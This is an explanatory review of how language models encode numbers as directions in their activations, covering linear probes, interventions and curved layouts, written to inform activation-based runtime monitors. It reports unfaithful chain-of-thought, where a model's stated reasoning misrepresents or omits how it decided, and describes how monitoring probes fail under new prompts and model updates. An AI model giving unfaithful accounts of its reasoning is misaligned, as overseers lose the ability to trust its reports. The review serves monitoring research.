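# Numbers encoded as directions in language-model activations, and their use as runtime monitors

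## Activations, directions and what a number monitor would watch

Language models compute their answers using long lists of numbers called activations. These lists often encode quantities such as a person's birth year, the date of an event or the latitude of a city, and in many cases a weighted sum of the entries recovers the quantity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks, want to know whether a model's answers depend on these quantities. If they do, a program might check an answer by reading the quantities while the model runs.

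*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024) uses the example question "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", which contains no year. A model might recall two birth years from training (1985 and 1987), compare them and answer "Yes". It might also guess, and would be right about half the time. An observer who sees only the word "Yes" cannot tell which happened. Asking about many pairs of people helps a little, because a model that is nearly always right is not guessing at random. But it could still rely on some cue other than the years, and its average accuracy doesn't show how it reached any single answer.

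A model's written reasoning does not reliably show how it reached its answer either, which leaves its activations as the remaining place to look. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), researchers told a model to think step by step and asked whether the Ajay River lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, then asked the reverse. One of the two questions must have the answer "Yes", yet the model answered "No" in 198 of 200 runs on the first and 126 of 200 on the second, with plausible-looking reasoning for both. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes other cases in which the reasoning contains nothing false about the decision but omits important parts of it.

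### From tokens to activations

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. A stack of layers then works on these lists, and each layer adds its output to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at a token position the residual stream. In the notation of a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified:

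h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation at one token position after layer ℓ. The term Attn_ℓ comes from the layer's attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every token up to the current one and copies information from those tokens' residual streams in proportion to the weights. Only attention can carry information computed at the word "Messi" to the end of the question.

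The other term comes from the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. In the standard design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation, passes it through a non-linear function and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that MLPs often retrieve stored facts. This suggests that, for the Cristiano question, MLPs may add information about each person at the last token of the name, and attention heads may then carry it to the final token, where the model produces its answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues accordingly read activations at the last token of each name. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it.

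### Reading a number

A birth year need not be represented by any single entry of the list. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole activation space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Because the individual entries are arbitrary axes, researchers look for directions. A direction v is a unit vector in activation space. The coordinate of an activation h along v is the dot product v·h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

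A linear probe converts such a coordinate into a reading in years:

prediction = w·h + b

The vector w holds one weight for each entry of the activation, and b is a constant. To fit a probe for birth year, for example, a researcher collects activations for several thousand people whose birth years are known and chooses w and b to bring the predictions close to those years, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors. Fitting the probe does not change the model. The probe's direction is w divided by its length. A quantity is decodable if a probe can predict it accurately.

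The usual measure of accuracy is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

R² is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average year and 1 for a perfect probe. El-Shangiti and colleagues obtained R² above 0.8 for birth years, death years and latitudes with partial least squares, a relative of ordinary regression that uses a handful of directions. An R² of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained. If the birth years in a dataset have a standard deviation of 50 years, the typical error is √0.2 × 50, or about 22 years. The typical error in the difference between two people's birth years is about 32 years, if the two errors are independent. Such a probe can tell that someone born in 1850 was born before someone born in 1985, but it would be almost no use for ordering Cristiano and Messi, who were born two years apart.

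A high score also needs a control, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit a lot of noise. As a control, *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) fits a second readout to activations paired with shuffled target counts, then tests it on correctly paired data.

The birth years in the Cristiano question are stored quantities, which the model learned in training and the prompt does not give. In "Which is earlier, 1985 or 1987?" the years are stated quantities, so anyone can check a reading of them against the prompt. Checking a reading of a stored quantity requires an outside source, such as Wikidata, and the model may have learned a different year from the one listed there, or none. El-Shangiti and colleagues dealt with this by removing people whose birth years the model got wrong when asked directly. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted probes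 to each person's true birth year instead of the year the model gives, so some of their probes' error may come from years the model never learned correctly.

### Changing a number

A researcher fits a probe from outside, and the model may not compute anything like it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) calls the probe an external decoder, "not the model's own readout". To learn what the model depends on, researchers use interventions, in which they edit activations during a run and see how the output changes.

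In this invented example, each activation has two entries, the direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the probe has w = (6, 8) and b = 1900, so moving one unit along v raises the probe's reading by ten years. The activation for a person born in 1920 is (−2.8, 4.6). Its coordinate along v is 0.6 × (−2.8) + 0.8 × 4.6 = 2, so the probe's reading is 1900 + 10 × 2 = 1920. The activation for a person born in 1980 is (4, 7), which has coordinate 8 and reading 1980.

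An interchange replaces the coordinate in one run (the base) with the coordinate from another run (the source). With the 1920 person as base and the 1980 person as source:

new h = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v = (−2.8, 4.6) + 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 9.4)

The later layers then carry on from the edited activation.

| Activation | Entries | Coordinate along v | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
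| Base, born 1920 | (−2.8, 4.6) | 2 | 1920 |
| Source, born 1980 | (4, 7) | 8 | 1980 |
| Base after interchange | (0.8, 9.4) | 8 | 1980 |
| Base after ablation | (−4, 3) | 0 | 1900 |

The probe now reads 1980 for the person born in 1920, but that follows from the arithmetic, so evidence about whether the model uses v has to come from the output. If the prompt is the person's name followed by "was born in 19" and the model uses v, the next digit should move from 2 towards 8. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2-7B. If the prompt instead asks whether the person was born before somebody born in 1950, "Yes" should become "No". If the output doesn't change, the test gives no sign that the model uses v at that layer and position, however well the probe reads it. If the output does change, the cause must be something along v, because the part of the activation at right angles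 to v is the same as before. The model therefore uses v, though v may carry more than the year.

Ablation sets the coordinate along v to 0. In the example, it turns (−2.8, 4.6) into (−4, 3), and the probe then reads 1900 for everyone in the dataset. A model that depends on v should get worse at putting people in order of birth. Any deletion does some damage, so researchers compare the damage with that from deleting a random direction, or a random subspace (a set of several directions) of the same size. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) made this comparison for a model's count of the characters in a line of text. Deleting the subspace that held the count had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. A null result from ablation is harder to interpret, because deleting one direction can leave the quantity readable by a newly fitted probe, as *Refit the Probe* (2026)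 reports, so the model may still have access to it too.

Both edits need a direction to start from. A probe offers one candidate. Distributed Alignment Search, or DAS, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looks for a direction by its effect on the output. With a single direction for birth years it goes like this:

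1. Pick a random direction and a large set of base and source prompts.
2. For each pair, interchange the coordinate along the direction and let the model finish its run.
3. Compare the output with the one that the source's year should produce, such as the digit 8 for a source born in the 1980s.
4. Turn the direction slightly so that the mismatch shrinks, by gradient descent, without touching the model's weights.
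5. Repeat until the mismatch stops falling.

The general form of DAS searches for a rotation. It rotates the activation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation matters using a small network that computes "p and q". The network adds two hidden values and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 when p is false and q is true, and 0.60 and 1.28 when both are true. If the first hidden value represented only p, copying it from the second run into the first should change the output to "true". The sum is instead 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays "false", because each hidden value mixes p and q. After a rotation by 20 degrees, each coordinate corresponds to one input, and swapping the coordinate for p gives "true".

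DAS is so flexible that it can find structure that training did not put there. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights and could not manipulate the small ones, but they had more success as they made the hidden layer much larger than the input. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) therefore includes a run of DAS on a seven-billion-parameter model with random weights, as well as interchanges along a random direction in the trained model.

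### Readable, used, and right in deployment

A runtime monitor reads a deployed model's activations while the model is answering and flags anything that looks wrong. Google DeepMind has deployed probes of this general kind on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe computes a score from the activations on the prompt and triggers a countermeasure if the score is above a threshold. The probe adds little computation because the model already computes the activations to answer the prompt.

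A number monitor for the Cristiano question could follow the same pattern. It would read a year at the last token of each name, subtract one year from the other, and raise a flag if the order contradicted the model's answer or the gap were smaller than the probe's usual error. The absence of a flag would show that the answer depends on the two years only if the number can be read from the activations, the model uses what the probe reads, and the reading stays accurate in deployment.

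Readability is the easiest of these to establish. The evidence is a probe's R² on people held out from the fitting, compared with a control such as shuffled labels.

Only interventions can show that a model uses a direction, and a probe with an excellent score can still fail them. Vilhelmsson Emneby and colleagues fitted a plain least-squares probe on 8,000 prompts, and it explained about 93 percent of the variance in birth years in Llama-2-7B on those same prompts. But swapping activations between prompts along the probe's direction left the mismatch between the predicted decade and the source prompt's decade as large as with no edit. Penalizing large weights when fitting the probe partly fixes this. Barez and colleagues also treat probing as correlational evidence until an intervention supports it.

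A monitor can be of some help even without proof that the model uses the information the probe reads. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave a small open model, Pythia-1.4B, prompts that listed six entities with a task for each and then asked for the task of one entity. The fully trained model got 272 of 400 trials wrong, and in 225 of those a probe picked out the right task from the activations. In those 225 trials, the probe's reading disagreed with the model's answer, so a monitor would have had good reason to raise a flag, even though nobody knew why the model had erred. Agreement is harder to interpret, because a model may hold both birth years in its activations and still say "Yes" out of a general tendency to say yes. The monitor would then read the correct order, find that the answer matched, and let a guess through. Interventions made before deployment can make this unlikely, but their results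 are usually averages over many prompts, while the monitor has to judge one answer.

To know whether a monitor's readings will stay accurate in deployment, developers have to test it on new kinds of prompts and on updated versions of the model. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats measurement and intervention as separate uses of a direction, and warns that a direction learned in one context often fails in another, for example when the prompt style changes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for harmful requests, personal data and similar targets, then updated the models. Duan counted a drop of 0.05 or more in AUC, a ranking score on which chance is 0.5, as a large loss. Storing the weights at lower precision caused such a loss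 in 1 to 3 percent of cases, and fine-tuning did in 43 to 54 percent.

Unlike those probes, which sort prompts into two classes, a monitor that compares two years subtracts one reading from the other. This cancels the constant b, so an update that shifted every activation by the same amount would not affect the comparison. But subtraction would not correct for a change in the direction that encodes the information. Duan's results suggest that fine-tuning changed this direction and left the information in place, because probes retrained on the updated activations recovered most of the lost accuracy.

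## How numbers are laid out in a model's activations

The simplest way to encode a quantity is along a straight line in activation space, with equal differences in the quantity represented by equal distances along the line. Early studies of dates, places and written numbers found encodings close enough to this for linear probes to work. Later studies found uneven spacing, separate codes for each digit, circles and curved paths. Anyone designing a number monitor needs to know which of these layouts the model has, because each causes different errors in a linear probe.

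### Dates and places

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran lists of names through the Llama-2 models and saved the activation at the last token of each name. Three lists held places, in the world (39,585 names), the United States (29,997) and New York City (19,838). The other three held 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. For each list they fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. These are the R² scores on names held out from the fitting, 60 percent of the way through the layers:

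| Quantity | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude, world | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Latitude and longitude, United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Latitude and longitude, New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Death year of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Publication date of headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The linear probe's scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the date or location before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. A small non-linear network scored at best slightly higher than the linear probe, and sometimes lower.

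Even the best of these probes is imprecise. Its R² of 0.885 would mean a typical error of about 7 years if the release dates were spread evenly over the 70 years.

Probes can recover the order of events more easily than their exact dates. Gurnee and Tegmark refitted their probes on only the first few principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. As they added components, the rank correlation, which depends only on whether the predictions are in the right order, rose much faster than R². They took this to mean that the model has its own coordinates for time and space, and that a probe needs many more weights to convert them into calendar years or degrees of latitude and longitude.

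A probe for latitude could score well even on a model that doesn't encode latitude. If the model only had a separate direction for each country, the probe could weight each direction by that country's latitude and place every city at its country's center. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, then tested it on the missing country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, which would be 0.5 by chance. In Llama-2-7B, leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.170. Leaving out whole centuries of historical figures raised it only from 0.129 to 0.133. Separate country directions may therefore explain part of the probe's accuracy on places, but separate century directions seem to explain little of its accuracy on death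 years.

None of this shows that the model uses the directions, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge. They offer some evidence of use from single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. In Llama-2-7B, they set one such neuron to a range of values while the model completed sentences saying that a famous work "was written in 19". This could change the predicted decade for each work they tried. The result covers only one neuron and a few famous titles, and they did not change activations along the probe's own direction.

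The map itself also appears in newer models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that a linear probe could recover it in all 17 models tested, which came from five developers and had up to 72 billion parameters.

### Numbers written in the prompt

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) studied quantities stated in the prompt, rather than stored quantities like those above. They wrote 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits, and gave them to Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. Their ridge probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number because the raw values ranged too widely for a stable fit. R² was high at every layer of all three models.

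That score could mostly reflect the lengths of the numbers. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a probe that used only the digit count would reach an R² of about 0.99 on this dataset. Something like this seems to happen in the first layer of Llama-2-7B, where the predictions fall into flat bands, one for each length. To control for length, Zhu and colleagues fitted probes to random numbers with the same number of digits as the real ones. The real numbers were consistently easier to predict, so the activations encode more than length. At every layer, though, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1 percent of the true value.

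To find out whether the model uses such a direction, they fitted a probe to Mistral-7B's own answers at the last token of the prompt. They then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model answered 1,000 four-digit problems:

new h = h + 2d

Here d is the probe's direction. Zhu and colleagues applied the edit at six consecutive layers for every token of the answer, and counted it as a success if the answer increased. The highest success rate was 73 percent, at layers 14 to 19. The two baselines replaced d with either the activation itself, scaled to length 1, or a random unit vector. Their discussion of the result mentions only the scaled-activation baseline, which the probe's direction beat by a large margin.

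Counting an edit as successful whenever the answer gets larger is a loose criterion, because an edit that merely scrambled the answer might raise it about half the time. In the one successful case Zhu and colleagues print, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6,455 to 12,515, nearly double. Pushing the activation the other way to lower the answer gave a similar pattern across layers, so the direction probably does carry some information about size. But when they moved the activation just far enough for the probe's output to match a chosen new value, the model still gave its old answer.

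Probes can also recover quantities that the model has to work out. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model sequences in which the differences between consecutive numbers repeated but the numbers themselves did not. From about the eighth layer, a linear probe fitted at the relevant number could recover the latest difference with an R² above 0.8. The same probe fitted at the wrong position had an R² below zero. When the researchers copied activations from such a sequence into a run on a constant sequence (100, 100, 100 and so on), the model became more likely to answer with 100 plus the copied difference.

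### Uneven spacing

A weighted sum of activations can recover the order of numbers even if they are not evenly spaced. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, measured the spacing using groups of numbers near successive powers of ten. They projected the activations onto the first principal component and averaged the positions in each group. Their index β is roughly the ratio of each gap between neighboring groups to the gap before it. On an evenly spaced line, the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line, the two gaps are equal, so β is 1.

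β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33 across six models, which is far closer to logarithmic than to even spacing. It was 0.83 in Llama-2-7B and 1.05 in Mistral-7B. When AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced principal components with partial least squares, β rose to 2.62 in Llama-2-7B and to about 15, with a large margin of error, in Mistral-7B. Partial least squares is fitted to the numbers themselves, so it favors directions along which they look evenly spaced. A researcher who only fits probes could therefore miss the compression.

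Some of the apparent number line may come from length, since larger numbers take more tokens in some models. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, the strings were ordered almost as well as the numbers, with rank correlations of 0.89 for strings and 0.94 and 0.96 for numbers. The first component explained about twice as much of the variance for numbers, so length probably doesn't account for all of the ordering. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation for numbers was only 0.41, so its β of 1.14 means little.

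*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) treats these results and those of Zhu and colleagues as opposite findings, and reconciles them by noting that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. The two may conflict less than the paper suggests, because Zhu and colleagues fitted their probes to the logarithms of the numbers. "Linearly" in their title means that the probe is a linear function of the activation, which doesn't require the numbers to be evenly spaced.

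The argument about short ranges matters for dates because, between 1900 and 2000, a logarithmic scale departs from a straight line by at most about 0.6 years. A probe for twentieth-century birth years could therefore assume even spacing with almost no loss of accuracy, but the same assumption would be badly wrong for numbers from 1 to 1,000,000.

### Separate digits

Llama 3 8B's arithmetic errors suggest that it represents numbers by their digits. If it kept each number only as a position on a line, its mistakes should usually land near the right answer. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that when the model added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, and about 80 percent of them changed a single digit of the answer. The model was also no better at comparing two numbers that differed in the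 hundreds digit (92 percent correct) than two that differed in the units digit (94 percent), even though the same change of digit makes a gap a hundred times wider in the hundreds place.

They proposed that the model encodes each digit as a point on its own circle. For a quantity x that repeats every T steps, the code is:

circle_T(x) = (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

With T = 10, the digits 0 to 9 are 36 degrees apart on a circle. Levy and Geva fitted one linear map for each digit of a number to predict the digit's two coordinates from the activation. They converted the coordinates into an angle and rounded it to the nearest digit. They fitted the maps on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. Averaged over all but the first few layers, the method recovered every digit of a number 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. Accuracy was around 70 percent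 in base 5 and under 20 percent in most other bases. Placing the whole number on a single circle of 2,000 steps worked less than 1 percent of the time.

An invented example shows how the layouts respond to the same small error. Suppose that a model encodes numbers below 1,000, and that every coordinate comes out 0.01 too high:

| Code | Coordinates for 375 | 375 is read as | 5 is read as |
|---|---|---|---|
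| Linear, x/1000 | 0.375 | 385 | 15 |
| Logarithmic, log₁₀(x)/3 | 0.858 | 402 | 5.4 |
| Digits, three circles | Angles of 108°, 252° and 180° | 375 | 5 |

Noise throws the linear code off by 10, whatever the size of the number. It throws the logarithmic code off by about 7 percent, which is about 0.35 for 5 but about 26 for 375. The digit code still gives the right number, because each angle moves by less than one degree and rounds to the correct digit. Levy and Geva suggest that models may learn such codes because they are robust to noise.

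A larger error can change a digit in the digit code. If the first coordinate of the hundreds circle came out 0.4 too low, the angle would move from 108 to about 127 degrees, the nearest digit would become 4, and the reading would jump from 375 to 475. Llama 3 8B made this kind of mistake when adding numbers.

Decoding a number from the digit code also requires computing angles. A single weighted sum of the six coordinates can explain at most about 63 percent of the variance in the numbers from 0 to 999. If a model encoded numbers only as digit circles, a linear probe for the whole number would do poorly, even though the activations would encode the number exactly.

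Interventions suggest that models use the separate digits. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle. This adds 5 to the digit and drops any carry, so editing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the intended number in only 10 to 15 percent of cases, but about half of its answers were within roughly one step of it in the edited digit. A comparable edit along a linear probe's direction produced the intended number less than 1 percent of the time.

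Zhu and colleagues had already found that a probe could read a value in Mistral-7B that the model did not use. Mistral-7B splits numbers into single digits. In 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation at the digit 6 with the activation at the second digit of 9999, where a probe can read the value of the digits so far, 99. If the model used that value, it should have treated the first number as 9978. It answered 7,212, which is 5978 + 1234, so the edit had changed only the second digit and the model had not used the running value at that position.

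### Circles and helices

Weekdays and months repeat, so a circle suits them better than a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for such shapes with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They grouped similar directions and examined the activations rebuilt from each group. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, weekdays and months lay around circles in calendar order.

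Two directions can encode two separate numbers that happen to appear together, such as latitude and longitude, rather than a single two-dimensional quantity. Engels and colleagues counted a shape as truly two-dimensional only if no rotation could split it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active at the same time. A circle meets this test because each coordinate constrains the other.

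A linear readout works poorly on numbers laid out in a circle. Suppose the months form a perfect circle, and we fit the best weighted sum of the two coordinates to the month's number. The fit has an R² of 0.63, but it gives 5.5 for both January and June, 7.5 for both July and December, and 2.8 for March, which places March before January. Because a circle has no endpoints, any weighted sum has to rise along one side and fall along the other. To determine which of two months comes first in the year, a monitor would have to compute the angle and then apply a rule about where the year begins.

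Integers seem to combine circles with a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B. They modeled the activation for a number a as:

h(a) = C × [a, circle_2(a), circle_5(a), circle_10(a), circle_100(a)]

The nine numbers in the bracket are the value a and two coordinates for each of the four circles. The matrix C, fitted by regression, converts them into an activation. With a single circle, the shape would be a helix, which moves forward as it turns, and the paper uses the same name for the version with four. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit.

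Circles make addition easy because adding two numbers is the same as adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252 degrees and 38 is at 288. Those angles add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180, the position of 5, the last digit of 65. On the circle with period 100, 27 is at 97.2 degrees and 38 is at 136.8, which add up to 234 degrees, the position of 65.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one addition problem and replaced the activation at the first number with the fitted values for a different number. They then measured how much the edit raised the model's score for the new correct answer, before the scores become probabilities. These are the best results over all layers for three of their six tasks:

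| Replacement | a + b | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation from the other run | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 4.25 | 4.85 |
| Polynomial with as many terms | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

The layout that matters depends on the task. For addition, the circles matter most and the line adds little. For division by 5, which depends mainly on how large the number is, a smooth polynomial without any circles did as well as the helix. A direction that looks unimportant in addition could therefore still matter in tasks that depend on size. On multiplication, the helix did much worse than the full activation, so the activations probably contain something that nobody has described yet.

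A linear probe does better with a helix than with a circle, because it can read the component that grows with the number and ignore the rest. It still has to stay within the range it was fitted on. In GPT-J, the first principal component is nearly linear from 0 to 99 and then jumps at 100, so a probe fitted on two-digit numbers could be badly wrong on three-digit ones.

### Curved paths for years

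Years have no natural period, but GPT-2 represents the years 1900 to 1999 along a curve rather than a straight line. Engels and colleagues had described this layout as circular. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) showed that the years form a single winding path when viewed in three dimensions. They linked each point to its ten nearest neighbors and measured distance from 1900 along the links. The resulting order matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

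They also explain that a model might bend the path because the bends let later layers extract more information without extra computation. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums of an activation. If the years lay on a straight line, every such sum would rise or fall steadily with the year, so none could be high for the 1970s and low for the decades before and after. If the path bends into extra dimensions, a weighted sum can follow the square of the year or peak in one decade.

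Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, turned this idea into a method. An ordinary probe predicts a target that the researcher has chosen, such as the year. Modell's probe chooses the target as well. It looks for a smooth function f of the year z, together with weights w and a constant b, that make this error small:

(f(z) − w·h − b)²

The function f must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be the best solution. Penalties keep f smooth and the weights small. The method then finds the next best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Together, the functions trace out the path.

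Modell applied it to Llama-2-7B and 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, taken from lists compiled by Gurnee and Tegmark. Modell used half of them for fitting and half for testing. Linear readouts could approximately separate each decade from the others, and some of the learned functions were easier to read than the release year itself. Modell then steered the model by adding vectors that follow the path, which could influence the release year the model gave for a work. Researchers had earlier run a similar test on birth years, along straight directions.

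Single neurons show the same mixture. Wu and colleagues found neurons that track the size of a number in all 17 of their models. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, the top ones all rose or fell steadily as the number increased. When they ranked them with a quadratic fit, they found hundreds to thousands of neurons in every model that peaked at a middle value. The linear ranking missed these because a neuron that peaks in the middle has a low linear correlation with the number.

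Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare several possible layouts. For each one, they define how far apart any two values should be. On a line, the distance between two dates is the number of days between them, while a circle puts December 31 next to January 1. They then find the linear projection of the activations that best reproduces those distances and score it on held-out examples. Calendar dates fit a circle, while other temporal quantities fit lines or clusters. Different shapes often score similarly, so they needed repeated statistical tests to choose between them. They also found that the shape changes with the question that follows the date, so a monitor that assumes one layout may not work for every kind of prompt.

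### Which tasks use the curves

A model may represent days or months as a circle in its activations without computing by moving around that circle. Engels and colleagues edited the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models use them for questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced similar questions through Llama-3.1-8B and found a less direct method. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

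They used Distributed Alignment Search to find where the model does the addition. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add between prompts and get the expected answer more than 95 percent of the time. Just after the MLP, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, while swapping the result began to work. Yet they found no reliable circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25, although the circle was present throughout at the word "August".

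Swaps between different kinds of question support this account. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied the result of the August question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The shared sums lie on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which fit decimal numbers rather than a twelve-month year. Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's MLP, do much of this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

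The model's mistakes are also consistent with it adding the numbers and then converting the sum into a month. It got 82 percent of the month questions right when the step was at most a year, and most of its errors came where the answer passed the end of the year. A model that moved around a circle would have no special trouble there. Even on questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying the result into an addition problem produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases, so in those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

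The two groups' findings are compatible. Moving August to another point on its circle changes the starting month the model uses, and therefore the answer, even if the addition happens elsewhere in decimal form. However, Feucht and colleagues had to make the decimal circles ten times their normal size to control the steered sums, which suggests that the model also has other sources for the answer.

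The curve seems to help directly with counting characters. To break lines at a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains. The model in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* represents that count along a curved path, and needed it mainly where a line was about to end. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests whether the shape of such a path matters by fine-tuning a model with different targets for its internal count. The average line-breaking error was 8.4 characters when the target was an evenly spaced line and 7.3 when it was an ideal helix. Training on the line-breaking task itself, with no target for the count, gave a much lower error of 4.6.

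The helix did slightly better than the straight line, but neither shape was what the model depended on most. Before any fine-tuning, an ideal helix explained 69 percent of the variance for counts between 20 and 150, but only 18 percent when the range extended to 300. A probe built on the helix would therefore fail on long lines of text even though it worked well on ordinary ones.

### The order in which a model learned facts

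Some quantities that can be read from a model's activations never appear in any text. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about people, one after another. They replaced every name with a random string so that the model could not rely on prior knowledge. They then averaged the activations for each set on a new kind of question. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training.

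A linear probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with more than 90 percent accuracy, including people not used to fit it. Neighboring sets were harder to separate. Accuracy fell to chance, 50 percent, when the labels were shuffled or when the model had learned all six sets mixed together from the start. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also balanced the data for the model's confidence, its training loss and the size of the activations, and none of these fully explained the result.

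The direction seems to track how recently the model was trained on a fact, though not perfectly. Retraining the model on one of the earlier sets moved that set to the most recent end of the line. Training longer on a set also pushed it toward that end. But after 30 further rounds of training on all six sets mixed together, when every fact was equally recent, a newly fitted probe could still separate the first set from the last with about 63 percent accuracy.

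Nothing in the training rewarded the model for keeping a record of training order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the record persists because training puts no pressure on the model to erase a harmless distinction. The model can learn to use the record. After fine-tuning on questions about training order, it named the right stage for about 80 percent of the strings left out of that fine-tuning. Before the fine-tuning, the order could be read from the activations, but there was no sign that the model's answers depended on it. A birth year could likewise be readable from the activations without affecting the model's answers.

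## How the fitting method decides which direction a probe finds

Many different weighted sums of an activation can predict the same number about equally well. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 entries, and a probe for birth year can gain a little accuracy from almost any direction. The fitting method determines how much weight each direction gets, and therefore which direction a researcher then tests with interventions. Three common methods are ordinary least squares, ridge regression and partial least squares.

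### What each method rewards

Ordinary least squares minimises only the sum of squared errors, so it allows a huge weight if that improves the fit even slightly.

Ridge regression, with its penalty on large weights, minimises:

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The researcher sets the penalty λ, which does not apply to b. With λ = 0, ridge regression is ordinary least squares. A larger λ favors directions along which the activations vary a lot, because a small weight on such a direction is enough to change the prediction. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by accuracy on held-out names.

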